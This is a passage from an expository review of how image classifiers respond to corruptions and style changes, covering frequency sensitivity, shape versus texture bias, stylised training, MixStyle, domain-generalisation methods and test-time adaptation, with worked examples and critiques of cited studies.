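| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 60 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 89 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 90 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 |

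To see what each corruption changes, the team subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one and took the Fourier transform of the difference. Fog and contrast mostly changed the low frequencies. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs have most of their energy in the low ones, so noise is strongest relative to the image at high frequencies.

The heat maps fitted this account. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made networks much more tolerant of high frequencies but less tolerant of low ones. When the team added noise containing only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

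Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how the results are averaged. It raised mean accuracy from 77% to 81%, but the mean corruption error, which divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error, worsened from 100 to 108. The ordinary network's error on brightness changes was only 5%, so a rise to 13% more than doubled the ratio for that corruption.

Frequency alone does not fully explain how robust a network is to fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. This made the network worse on fog at every severity, and at the highest one accuracy fell from 74% to 46%. The training did make the network more tolerant of single low-frequency waves. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily because photographs contain less information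 there. Real fog also has a structure that the random noise lacks, which may matter too.

The trade-off isn't inevitable either. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, raised accuracy on both fog and contrast to 95%, even without its brightness and contrast changes. Accuracy fell on only one of the 15 corruptions, pixelation.

### Fine detail that people overlook

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They show eight test images for which a ResNet-18 misclassified the low-frequency part but correctly classified the high-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, while the high-frequency part is barely recognizable. These are selected examples, so they show that such cases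 exist but not how common they are.

The same study suggests that fine detail alone is a poor basis for learning. Networks trained only on the low-frequency parts of images scored between 62% and 77% on the original test images, depending on the cutoff. Networks trained only on the high-frequency parts scored between 9% and 20%, where guessing gives 10%, although they had learned their training images almost perfectly. The 50% that Yin and colleagues reported may be higher because they filtered the test images as well. A network trained only on faint detail may perform poorly on images that also contain strong low frequencies.

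Wang and colleagues also trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. This network learned almost nothing from heavily low-pass-filtered versions of the training images, whereas a network trained with the correct labels could already classify about 40% of them after one pass through the data. The preference for coarse structure therefore seems to come partly from the labels, since people label images by what they can see.

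More recent models also differ in how much fine detail their features retain. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this by training a simple classifier on the features of filtered images, with 16 examples per class. With only the frequencies above 32 cycles per image, DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, scored 56.1% across 11 datasets, or 65% of its normal accuracy. CLIP scored 36.7%, or 49% of its normal accuracy. Because the classifier was trained as well as tested on filtered images, the scores measure what information the features contain, not what either model would ordinarily use. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) found that DINOv3 depended mainly on low frequencies in a different task, telling real images from generated ones.

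### Frequency shortcuts

A network may also depend on different frequencies for different classes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, define a frequency shortcut as a small set of frequencies that a network relies on to recognise a particular class. They first made artificial images in which one class had energy in only one of four frequency bands. Networks learned that class first, even when its band was the highest. Earlier work on curve fitting had found that networks learn low frequencies first, but in classification the order apparently depends on which frequencies separate the classes most easily.

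To find shortcuts in photographs, the team deleted one frequency at a time and recorded how much the network's loss rose for a given class. They then kept the 5% of frequencies that mattered most to that class, deleted the rest from every test image, and ran the network on the results. If the remaining frequencies act as a shortcut, the network should still recognise images of the class and start giving its label to images of other classes.

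For a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes, the zebra frequencies met both conditions. The network still recognised 80% of the zebras, and the share of other animals and vehicles that it labelled as zebras rose from 0.2% to 12%. For container ships, the figures were 54% and 19%. A ResNet-50 depended less on the zebra frequencies but learned a shortcut for airliners. Training on stylised images, which should weaken texture cues, produced a strong shortcut for Siamese cats. Given only the Siamese cat frequencies, the network labelled 55% of the other images as Siamese cats.

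The result in the second condition has another possible explanation. An image with 95% of its frequencies missing is unlike anything in the training set, but the network still has to output one of ten labels. Some of the "cat" predictions may be its default output for unfamiliar images.

Wang and colleagues argue that shortcuts harm generalisation, and they tested this on drawings, toys and sculptures of related objects. They counted a horse image as correct if the network classified it as a zebra, because the two animals have a similar shape, and the ResNet-18 did so for only 3% of the horses. This result is weak evidence of a fault, because stripes are what separate a zebra from a horse. Their follow-up, *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025), is a better test. They found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained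 on the full ImageNet. The shortcuts mostly matched textures, and they could support good accuracy on shifted test sets that kept the texture but hindered it on renditions such as drawings.

### The human frequency channel

People recognise objects from a narrower range of spatial frequencies than networks do. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) measured this range using ImageNet photographs converted to greyscale, with contrast cut to 20% and noise added in one frequency band at a time. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the images into 16 categories. For each band, the study found the amount of noise that reduced accuracy to 50%. The less noise this took, the more important the band was for recognition.

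They fitted a bell curve to these thresholds and took its width at half its height as the bandwidth, measured in octaves (doublings of frequency). The human bandwidth was 1.0 octave, with greatest sensitivity at around 28 to 56 cycles per image. This is fairly fine detail, repeating every four to eight pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to almost 6 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise that is too coarse or too fine to affect people can therefore still disrupt a network.

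Networks with narrower channels had a higher shape bias, and bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust, but in their own results, the adversarially trained networks that best resisted adversarial attacks had the widest channels.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by changing the frequencies directly. The study began with networks that were trained to match recordings of human brain activity and that resist adversarial attacks better than ordinary networks. The more these networks relied on the human band, the more robust they were (rank correlation 0.98).

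They then trained ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes, replacing 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which only one frequency band kept its phases. Randomizing the other phases destroyed the structure in those bands without changing the amplitudes. The networks came to rely more on the chosen band, but steering them towards the human band made them less robust to adversarial attacks, especially when 50% of the images were replaced. Steering them towards low frequencies gave small gains at best, and training on ordinary filtered images gave none. The near-perfect correlation was therefore probably a by-product of training on brain activity. The experiment used one small architecture and measured only adversarial robustness, so a narrower channel could still improve robustness to fog or an unfamiliar drawing style.

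### High frequency, texture and irrelevant detail

High frequencies carry sharp edges as well as texture, and texture is not always detail that a network should ignore. Black and white stripes with sharp borders illustrate the role of high frequencies in edges. The Fourier transform splits the stripes into a wave with one cycle per pair of stripes, a wave with three times the frequency and a third of the amplitude, another with five times the frequency and a fifth of the amplitude, and so on. The borders are sharp because all these waves line up there. A low-pass filter that keeps only the first wave preserves the rough position of the stripes but removes their sharp edges.

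The outline of a chair is also spread across many frequencies, and the high ones give its precise location. A photograph without its low frequencies often looks like a line drawing, which shows almost nothing but shape. The bilateral filter that Burgert and colleagues used to suppress texture removes less shape information than a filter that cuts all high frequencies, because it preserves strong edges.

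Texture has no fixed frequency either. If 20 of a zebra's dark stripes cross a photograph, the pattern has about 20 cycles per image. From half the distance, the same coat has about 10. Many bottles together or a wall of large stones can be a coarse texture.

The importance of fine detail depends on the task. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images such as tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces, where fine patterns matter more than outlines. Networks trained on these images still relied mostly on a few low frequencies, which the team links to shading and camera effects. Deleting those frequencies from the training and test images raised ordinary accuracy by up to 10%, but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

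Accuracy on foggy images rose by up to 40% when Şirin and colleagues deleted the low frequencies, but they had added the fog beforehand, so the filter also removed much of it. Their test on ordinary photographs avoids this problem. Without the low frequencies, networks trained on four kinds of setting, such as grass or water, were up to 8% more accurate in a new one. The misleading information in these photographs was coarse, so blurring would have kept it.

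### Blurring and low-pass filtering as a remedy

The last column of the CIFAR-10-C table gives results for a network with a fixed low-pass filter built in. The filter let through waves of up to seven cycles in each direction, about a fifth of all the Fourier coefficients. Clean accuracy fell by four points, while accuracy under glass blur rose by 31. Blur had little effect because it removes fine detail, which the network never received. Accuracy under noise improved less, since a low-pass filter can't remove the low-frequency part of the noise. Accuracy fell under fog and contrast changes, probably because the network had no fine detail to use when the coarse structure changed.

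The balance was less favourable on ImageNet, where Yin and colleagues kept only waves of up to 22 cycles in each direction, or 4% of the coefficients. Clean accuracy fell from 76% to 71%, a surprisingly small loss given that the filter removed nearly all of the band that people rely on most. Accuracy rose from 42% to 60% under glass blur, but fell from 57% to 40% under fog and from 66% to 57% under JPEG compression. The average over 12 corruptions rose from 51% to 52%. A mild high-pass filter raised accuracy under fog to 65% but lowered it under blur and noise.

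A network can still use fine detail if only some of its training images are blurred. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that networks trained on sharp images scored about 20% on strongly blurred ones. Blurring 10 to 20% of the training images raised this to over 80%. As the blurred share grew, accuracy on sharp images declined, especially with stronger blur. The networks were tested on the same kind of blur they were trained on, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit extends to other changes.

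In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) trained a network on blurred images first, imitating the blurred vision of newborn babies. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on strongly blurred images for 13 passes through the data, then mainly on mildly blurred ones for 27, then mostly on sharp ones for 160. To stop it from forgetting what it had learned, they kept blurring some images until the end of training, 6.5% strongly and 13.5% mildly. Corruption error fell by up to 8.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 4.4% on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, while accuracy on clean images dropped slightly. Performance improved on most of the 15 types of corruption.

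Instead of training on blurred images directly, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, penalised a network when its early features differed between an input and a low-pass-filtered copy. The training loss was

L = L_class + 0.2 · L_match,

where L_class is the usual classification loss and L_match the mean squared difference between the two sets of features. On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy under blur rose from 70.9% to 72.8%. But accuracy fell from 70.8% to 68.8% under fog, from 53.8% to 52.6% under low contrast and from 53.4% to 45.9% under impulse noise. Over all corruptions the gain was 0.3 points, and the results give no spread across training runs, so it could be chance. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points, although the abstract describes both of the study's methods as leaving it intact.

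A standard ResNet-18 can also reduce the L_match penalty just by making its features smaller. The step after each convolution rescales them, so the network remains as sensitive to fine detail as before. The study's other method used no filtering and did slightly better. Its contrastive loss pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. Clean accuracy rose by 1.4 points and average accuracy under corruption by 0.8.

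Despite their paper's title, Ranabhat and colleagues did not measure shape bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) measured it in networks trained on images that imitated the development of human sight. Gradually sharpening the images raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, and adding the development of colour vision brought it to 0.44. Imitating the development of contrast sensitivity, the ability to detect faint differences in brightness, produced much larger increases.

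## Training against changes of style and texture

Blurring removes the same kind of detail from every training image. Another way to make a network rely less on texture is to vary the texture at random and keep the label. If the same chair appears in training as a photograph, a watercolour and a picture with scrambled colours, its surface no longer predicts "chair" and the network has to use something else. A method can make these changes in the image or in the network's features. It can also leave the images unchanged and penalise features that differ between domains.

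### Altering the images

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. They used AdaIN, a fast style transfer method that passes the photograph and the painting through a network, gives each of the photograph's feature maps the mean and standard deviation of the painting's corresponding map, and turns the result back into an image. They made their cue-conflict images with a slower method, so a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet couldn't do well on them just by learning the artifacts AdaIN leaves in images.

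Local patches are of little use for classifying stylised images. After training on such images, the BagNet with 9-by-9-pixel patches had the right class among its top five guesses for only 10.0% of them, compared with 70.0% for ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images reached 79.0% on them. It also reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which is less surprising given that its training started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

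Training on stylised images alone lowered top-1 accuracy on photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both stylised images and photographs gave 74.6% and reduced the corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, with strong improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions. After further training on photographs alone, accuracy rose to 76.7%, slightly above the ordinary network's 76.1%. This gain may come from the extra training, since the network made 45 passes through a dataset twice as large and then 60 more through the photographs.

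Random convolutions change texture with less computation. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) filters each training image with a small grid of random weights, redrawn at every step. A small filter scrambles patterns of about its own size but leaves larger shapes in place. For example, suppose a filter replaces each pixel in the row (5, 5, 1, 1) with −1 times its value plus 0.5 times its right-hand neighbour, wrapping around at the end. The row becomes (−2.5, −4.5, −0.5, 1.5). Light and dark have swapped sides and the flat areas are now uneven, but there is still a step in the middle.

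AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines several simple alterations. It sends an image x through three chains C₁ to C₃, each made of one to three random operations such as rotating the image or reducing its number of brightness levels. It then blends the results with the original:

x_aug = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁C₁(x) + w₂C₂(x) + w₃C₃(x)),

where m and the weights w are random and the weights sum to 1. The blending keeps the image from drifting too far from a natural photograph. The training loss also includes a penalty when the network's predictions differ between the original and two altered copies, so the network has to give consistent answers as well as correct ones.

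Image generators can make larger changes. The usual method adds noise to a photograph and has a diffusion model remove it, guided by a text prompt. Adding a little noise gives a close copy, while adding a lot lets the model redraw almost everything. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods with matched training settings. In one experiment they trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 20 DomainNet photographs per class, plus five generated images for each photograph, and tested the classifiers on all six DomainNet domains. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the methods. DiffuseMix restyles a photograph and joins part of the result to part of the original. Diff-Mix replaces the object with one from another class and keeps the background.

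| Training images | Photographs | Clipart | Paintings | Sketches | Infographics | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 24.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| With DiffuseMix | 32.4 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| With Diff-Mix | 49.7 | 31.6 | 24.7 | 24.9 | 11.0 | 5.0 |

Much of the gain comes from the classifier being better overall, since 20 photographs per class is very little training data and accuracy on photographs also doubled. But accuracy on sketches rose from a tenth of the accuracy on photographs to half of it, so the classifier also lost less when the style changed. It may have learned about sketches from the generator, because the prompts named a domain as well as a class, and the generator had trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, presumably including many drawings. The result therefore doesn't show that a classifier can generalise from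 photographs to sketches. Doodles, which the generator probably draws less well, remained very hard to classify.

All of these methods assume that the label is still correct for the altered image. A generator can make the label wrong when classes differ in small details. On a dataset of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, the classifier trained without generated images scored 41.9%, and the four diffusion methods lowered this to between 32.9% and 39.0%. With five training images for each type of blood cell, a method that stayed close to the original photographs raised accuracy from 60.0% to 70.7%, but Diff-Mix lowered it to 58.0%.

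### Mixing feature statistics

Style transfer works because the mean and standard deviation of a feature map capture much of an image's style. A map that responds to fine stripes has a high mean for any stripy image, wherever the stripes are. A network can therefore change an image's style by changing these two numbers, without producing a new picture.

Instance normalization removes them. For a feature map x of one image,

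IN(x) = γ·(x − μ(x))/σ(x) + β,

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation over all positions in that map, and γ and β are learned numbers that are the same for every image. Suppose one row of a map is (5, 5, 1, 1). Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2, so before γ and β it becomes (1, 1, −1, −1). The brighter row (9, 9, 5, 5) and the higher-contrast row (7, 7, −1, −1) give exactly the same result. The output is invariant to both changes, but any class information in the mean is lost as well, such as how stripy an animal is.

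MixStyle, by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), keeps the statistics but makes them unreliable during training. It pairs each image x with another image x′ from the same batch and computes

MixStyle(x) = σ_mix·(x − μ(x))/σ(x) + μ_mix,

with σ_mix = λσ(x) + (1 − λ)σ(x′) and μ_mix = λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(x′).

Let x be the row (5, 5, 1, 1) again, let x′ have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and let λ be 0.75. The mixed mean is 0.75·3 + 0.25·10 = 4.75 and the mixed standard deviation is 0.75·2 + 0.25·4 = 2.5, so the row becomes (7.25, 7.25, 2.25, 2.25). The step between the second and third values stays in place, and the label is still that of x. MixStyle draws λ from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, so most images keep nearly all of their own statistics or take nearly all of their partner's. It is applied only in the early layers and to about half of the training batches, and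 it is switched off at test time.

On PACS, a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way on three domains averaged 79.5% accuracy on the fourth. MixStyle raised this to 82.8% when it paired images at random and 83.7% when it paired images from different domains. Most of the gain was on sketches, art and cartoons. Accuracy on photographs was already 96% and hardly changed.

The partner's statistics still come from the training data. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, replace them with random numbers, drawing the mean from −1 to 1 and the standard deviation from 0.1 to 1. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes and tested them on photographs cut into a 4-by-4 grid and shuffled. Shuffling suppresses shape, so lower accuracy is the intended result. The ordinary network classified 67% of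 these photographs correctly. The network trained with style blending, an earlier method that interpolates statistics between images much as MixStyle does, classified 51% correctly, and the one trained with random statistics 42%. The effect on cue-conflict images was smaller, with the number of answers that matched the shape rising from 63 to 86 out of 400.

### Aligning domains during training

If the training data comes from several domains, the domains themselves show which features are unstable. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, use this by adding a second classifier that tries to tell from the features which domain an image came from. The domain classifier learns to reduce its own loss, L_domain, while the layers that compute the features learn to reduce

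L_class − λ·L_domain.

The minus sign favours features that help to predict the label but don't help the domain classifier identify an image's domain. In one experiment, the team trained a network on labelled white-on-black handwritten digits and unlabelled digits blended into patches of colour photographs. Accuracy on the blended digits was 52.3% without the domain classifier and 76.7% with it. Training on labelled blended digits gave 96.0%, so alignment closed a little over half of the gap.

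Alignment can also do harm when the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains. If half of the photographs but only a tenth of the sketches show dogs, the network can make the features of the two domains indistinguishable only by giving some dogs the features of other animals.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) has a different aim. The features may differ between domains, but the same classifier should be the best one for them in every domain. A practical version multiplies the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and asks whether another value would have been better in some domain. With R_e(w) as the loss in domain e, the training loss is

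Σₑ [R_e(1) + λ·(dR_e/dw at w = 1)²].

If raising or lowering w would reduce the loss on sketches, the derivative is not zero, so the penalty grows and training pushes the network toward other features.

The main demonstration used coloured digits. The network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but the team flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so classifying perfectly by shape gave only 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, which made it a better cue than shape during training, but it matched only 10% of the time in the test. Test accuracy was 17.1% with ordinary training and 66.9% with invariant risk minimization. This shift is harder than covariate shift because the most likely label for the same red digit differs between training and test. The case is also artificial, because the training domains were built to differ in how often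 colour matches the label, and colour is the cue that fails in the test.

### Adjusting the network to the test images

Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which use the same formula as instance normalization but compute the mean and standard deviation over a whole batch of images. Each layer keeps a running average of these statistics during training and normally uses the stored values at test time. These values can be wrong for test images that look different from the training images. Suppose the stored mean is 3 and the stored standard deviation is 2, and fog turns the row (5, 5, 1, 1) into (7, 7, 5, 5). The layer then outputs (2, 2, 1, 1), but the later layers were trained on (1, 1, −1, −1). If fog has shifted the whole batch this way, the batch has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and normalizing with those values gives (1, 1, −1, −1) again.

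Researchers often call this remedy NORM. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the stored and the new statistics. For the mean,

μ = (N·μ_stored + n·μ_test)/(N + n),

where n is the number of test images and N sets how much to trust the stored value. On ImageNet-C, this lowered the corruption error of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 62.2, a larger drop than Stylized-ImageNet gave and without any retraining. The two results aren't quite comparable, because NORM gets to see unlabelled images with the corruption in question.

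TENT goes a step further and also adjusts γ and β on the test images. There are no labels to learn from, so it minimises the entropy of the network's predictions,

H = −Σ p·log p,

where p runs over the predicted probabilities of the classes. A two-class prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67, while one of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33, so TENT pushes the network towards confident answers. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) tested it on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The unadapted network misclassified 40.8% of the images, new batch statistics alone reduced this to 17.3%, and TENT reduced it to 14.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from the statistics. Minimising entropy also has an obvious risk, since a network can become more confident in wrong answers. Both methods need a reasonably mixed batch. If all the test images show elephants, the new statistics describe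 elephants as well as fog.

An experiment by Mummadi and colleagues helps explain why such small adjustments work. They retrained a network that had learned from ordinary photographs, changing only the γ and β of its normalization layers and using labelled corrupted images. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% under Gaussian blur and from 67% to 81% under frost. When they retrained the same parameters on stylised images, the network gave the shape answer on 130 of the 400 cue-conflict images, up from 63. The convolutions stayed the same in both cases, so the original network had apparently already learned many robust features but gave them little weight.

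### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for domain generalization, and most had outperformed ordinary training in the papers that introduced them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that these comparisons were unfair, because each team had chosen its own network, augmentation and tuning. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), compared 14 methods on seven datasets, including PACS and DomainNet, using a test bed called DomainBed. They gave every method the same random search over settings such as the learning rate, and used the same ResNet-50 for most datasets.

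Ordinary training, which pools the domains and minimises the average loss, scored 66.6% on average. The best method, which matches the correlations between features across domains, scored 67.5%, less than one point higher. Domain-adversarial training scored 66.1% and invariant risk minimisation 65.4%.

The results also depended on how the team chose the settings. On DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, invariant risk minimization scored 52.0% and ordinary training 51.5% when the team tuned both on held-out images from the training domains. When the team tuned them on the test domain, the scores were 67.7% and 57.8%. Invariant risk minimization had a real advantage in the second case, but the tuning used information that a user wouldn't have.

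MixStyle did no better under this protocol. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) found that it scored 85.2% on PACS, about the same as ordinary training, and 34.0% on DomainNet, where ordinary training exceeded 40%. MixStyle had less room to improve on PACS than in its original experiment because the baseline was higher, partly due to a larger network. Their own method, which averages the network's weights from many points during training, beat ordinary training by about three points on average across five datasets, although it does not specifically target style.

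The diffusion gains on DomainNet are more recent and much larger than any of these, but they don't overturn DomainBed's conclusion that a better training rule can extract very little more from fixed data. Li, Shi and colleagues included no alignment methods, trained on few photographs from a single domain, and used a generator with knowledge from outside the training data.

### Whether shape bias causes robustness

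Training on Stylized-ImageNet made ResNet-50 both more shape-biased and more robust. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to the shape bias, arguing that noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture while an object's shape stays relatively stable. This is plausible, but stylised training also shows the network each object with unusual colours, contrast and surface detail, and that variety could produce robustness by itself.

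Mummadi and colleagues separated the two explanations by training networks on edge maps, which are white outlines on black that have shape but no texture or variety of style. They also trained networks on stylised edge maps, and on equal blends of stylised edge maps and the original photographs. After the first stage of training, every network except the ordinary one continued training on its own images together with ordinary photographs. All of the networks ended with about 87% accuracy on clean images. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from them, and average accuracy over 15 corruptions.

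| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

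Training on edge maps more than tripled the shape bias but made the network slightly less robust than the ordinary one. The most robust network had the lowest shape bias of the five with altered training. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works as a strong augmentation and that the shape bias is a by-product. On this account, the network learns to give less weight to features that a change of style disrupts, many of which are also disrupted by noise or frost. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

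Their claim that the edge-map network is more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs depends on the measure. The edge-map network gave more shape answers (46 against 34), but its shape bias is lower by the usual ratio (75% against 94%). With only 100 images, neither measure is very precise. The two networks were also trained differently. In the second stage, edge maps had only a hundredth of the weight of photographs in the loss, whereas stylised photographs had full weight. Plain and stylised edge maps can be compared without this problem because both had the same low weight, and stylising the edge maps raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost ten points.

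In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested whether shape bias was related to generalization across 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. They used a single architecture because differences in architecture could produce a correlation unrelated to shape. Networks with more shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy on corrupted images and a moderate positive correlation with accuracy on renditions, sketches and stylised images. Among adversarially trained networks, performance on renditions and sketches was best at a shape bias of around 50% and declined above and below that level.

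A correlation with sketches makes sense, since they have little texture. But the group of tests that showed this correlation included stylised photographs, which favour any network trained on stylised images. The same study found no general benefit from relying on low frequencies, except against adversarial attacks. Networks that could recognise some high-pass-filtered images tended to do better on everything but adversarial attacks, although even the best recognised only 9% of such images.

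Heinert and colleagues used their own measure of shape bias and a wider range of pretrained models, including transformers and vision-language models. They too found that higher shape bias doesn't necessarily mean higher robustness to corruption.

Whether training on shape or on texture makes a network more robust may depend on the corruption. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) trained one ResNet-50 with half of its images replaced by edge maps or similar outlines, and another with half replaced by shuffled patches. The shape-trained network scored 45.6% on average over 15 corruptions, against 41.3% for the texture-trained one. The texture-trained network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which warps the image. Its lead was 6.6 points for zoom blur but only 0.3 for defocus blur. Blur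 and warping damage outlines, so texture can be the more reliable cue under those corruptions.

Qiu and colleagues then did the same with AugMix, splitting its operations into those that change colour and brightness but leave shapes intact, and those that shift, shear or rotate the image. The colour version scored 68.9% under reduced contrast and the spatial version 45.1%. Under motion blur, the scores were 50.9% and 66.9%. Full AugMix had the best average, 61.5%, against 58.1% and 55.4%. These differences may not involve shape or texture. Two of the colour operations change an image's contrast, and training on altered contrast should improve a network's performance when contrast is reduced. Qiu and colleagues mention this kind of resemblance between training alterations and test corruptions when discussing their first experiment. Without a network trained on unaltered images, one also can't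 tell which versions helped under a given corruption and which did harm.

How well networks do with shape or texture also depends on the class of object. Qiu and colleagues trained separate networks on outlines and on shuffled patches of 64 kinds of animal and 64 kinds of artefact, and tested each on corrupted images of its own type. For artefacts, the outline networks scored 34% and the patch networks 19%. For animals, the outline networks scored 25% and the patch networks 28%. A cup is recognisable by its form, but many mammals have similar outlines and different coats.

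These studies refute the claim that raising a network's shape-bias score makes it robust to corruption. They are weaker evidence against the idea that recognising shapes well helps, because, as Kim and colleagues showed, the usual score can rise while a network's sensitivity to shape falls, and vice versa. The case for relying on shape is strongest for sketches and other renditions that keep an object's outline but lose its surface texture.

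### Changing the architecture instead of the data

A network can also be made to use larger areas of an image without any new training images. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) does this by changing the max pooling in a pretrained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. Max pooling slides a small window over a feature map and keeps the largest value at each position. Dilation spreads out the points that the window samples. In one dimension, a window of three normally covers positions 1, 2 and 3, but with a dilation of 2 it covers 1, 3 and 5. Sawada and colleagues set the dilation to 2, froze all the convolutions and trained only the final classification layer on six small datasets. They compared this network with the unmodified one and with a network from earlier work that was trained on ImageNet with dilated convolutions. The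 table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Sketches | Silhouettes | Anime faces | Traffic signs | Textures | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 54.5 | 92.9 | 70.8 | 84.7 | 46.6 | 71.5 |
| Dilated max pooling | 53.6 | 93.4 | 69.2 | 86.4 | 42.9 | 58.7 |
| Dilated convolutions | 57.6 | 95.0 | 75.1 | 85.8 | 46.8 | 45.0 |

Dilated pooling helped on two datasets and hurt on four, including the sketches, where a preference for shape should have been most useful. The gain on silhouettes was about seven images out of 1,400. Sawada and colleagues read the loss of 12.8 points on dog breeds as a sign that the network now relies less on texture, but they didn't test it on cue-conflict images. A simpler explanation is that the frozen layers were trained with ordinary pooling, and the change gives them inputs they weren't trained on. The dog photographs also come from ImageNet,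 so the unmodified network had already learned those breeds and its accuracy had the furthest to fall.

Doubling the max-pooling dilation also widens the receptive field of each later feature by only four pixels, because a standard ResNeXt-50 has a single max-pooling layer, close to the input. That is unlikely to turn a texture detector into a shape detector. Dilated convolutions widen the receptive field at many layers, and the network trained with them did better on five of the six datasets, though it lost 26.5 points on dog breeds.

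To decide when dilated pooling is worth using, Sawada and colleagues propose a measure of how much a dataset depends on shape. They smooth away the fine texture of each image while keeping its strong edges, then compute how similar the result is to the original, with 1 meaning identical. Sketches scored 0.999 and dog breeds 0.699. They suggest dilated pooling for datasets that score above 0.8, but it reduced accuracy on two of the four datasets above that threshold.

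## Changing an image's Fourier amplitude while keeping its phase

MixStyle changes an image's style through two numbers per feature map. The Fourier transform allows more detailed changes to the image itself, because it separates each wave's strength (amplitude) from its position (phase). Several methods replace a training image's amplitudes with those of another image but keep the original phases, on the assumption that phase encodes the objects and their layout, and amplitude encodes style, such as lighting, contrast and texture.

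Signal-processing researchers had noticed by about 1980 that phase is important. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, illustrate this with a picture of a house. The house was still easy to recognise when they kept the phases and set every amplitude to the same constant, but it was hard to tell what the picture showed when they kept the amplitudes and made the phases constant.

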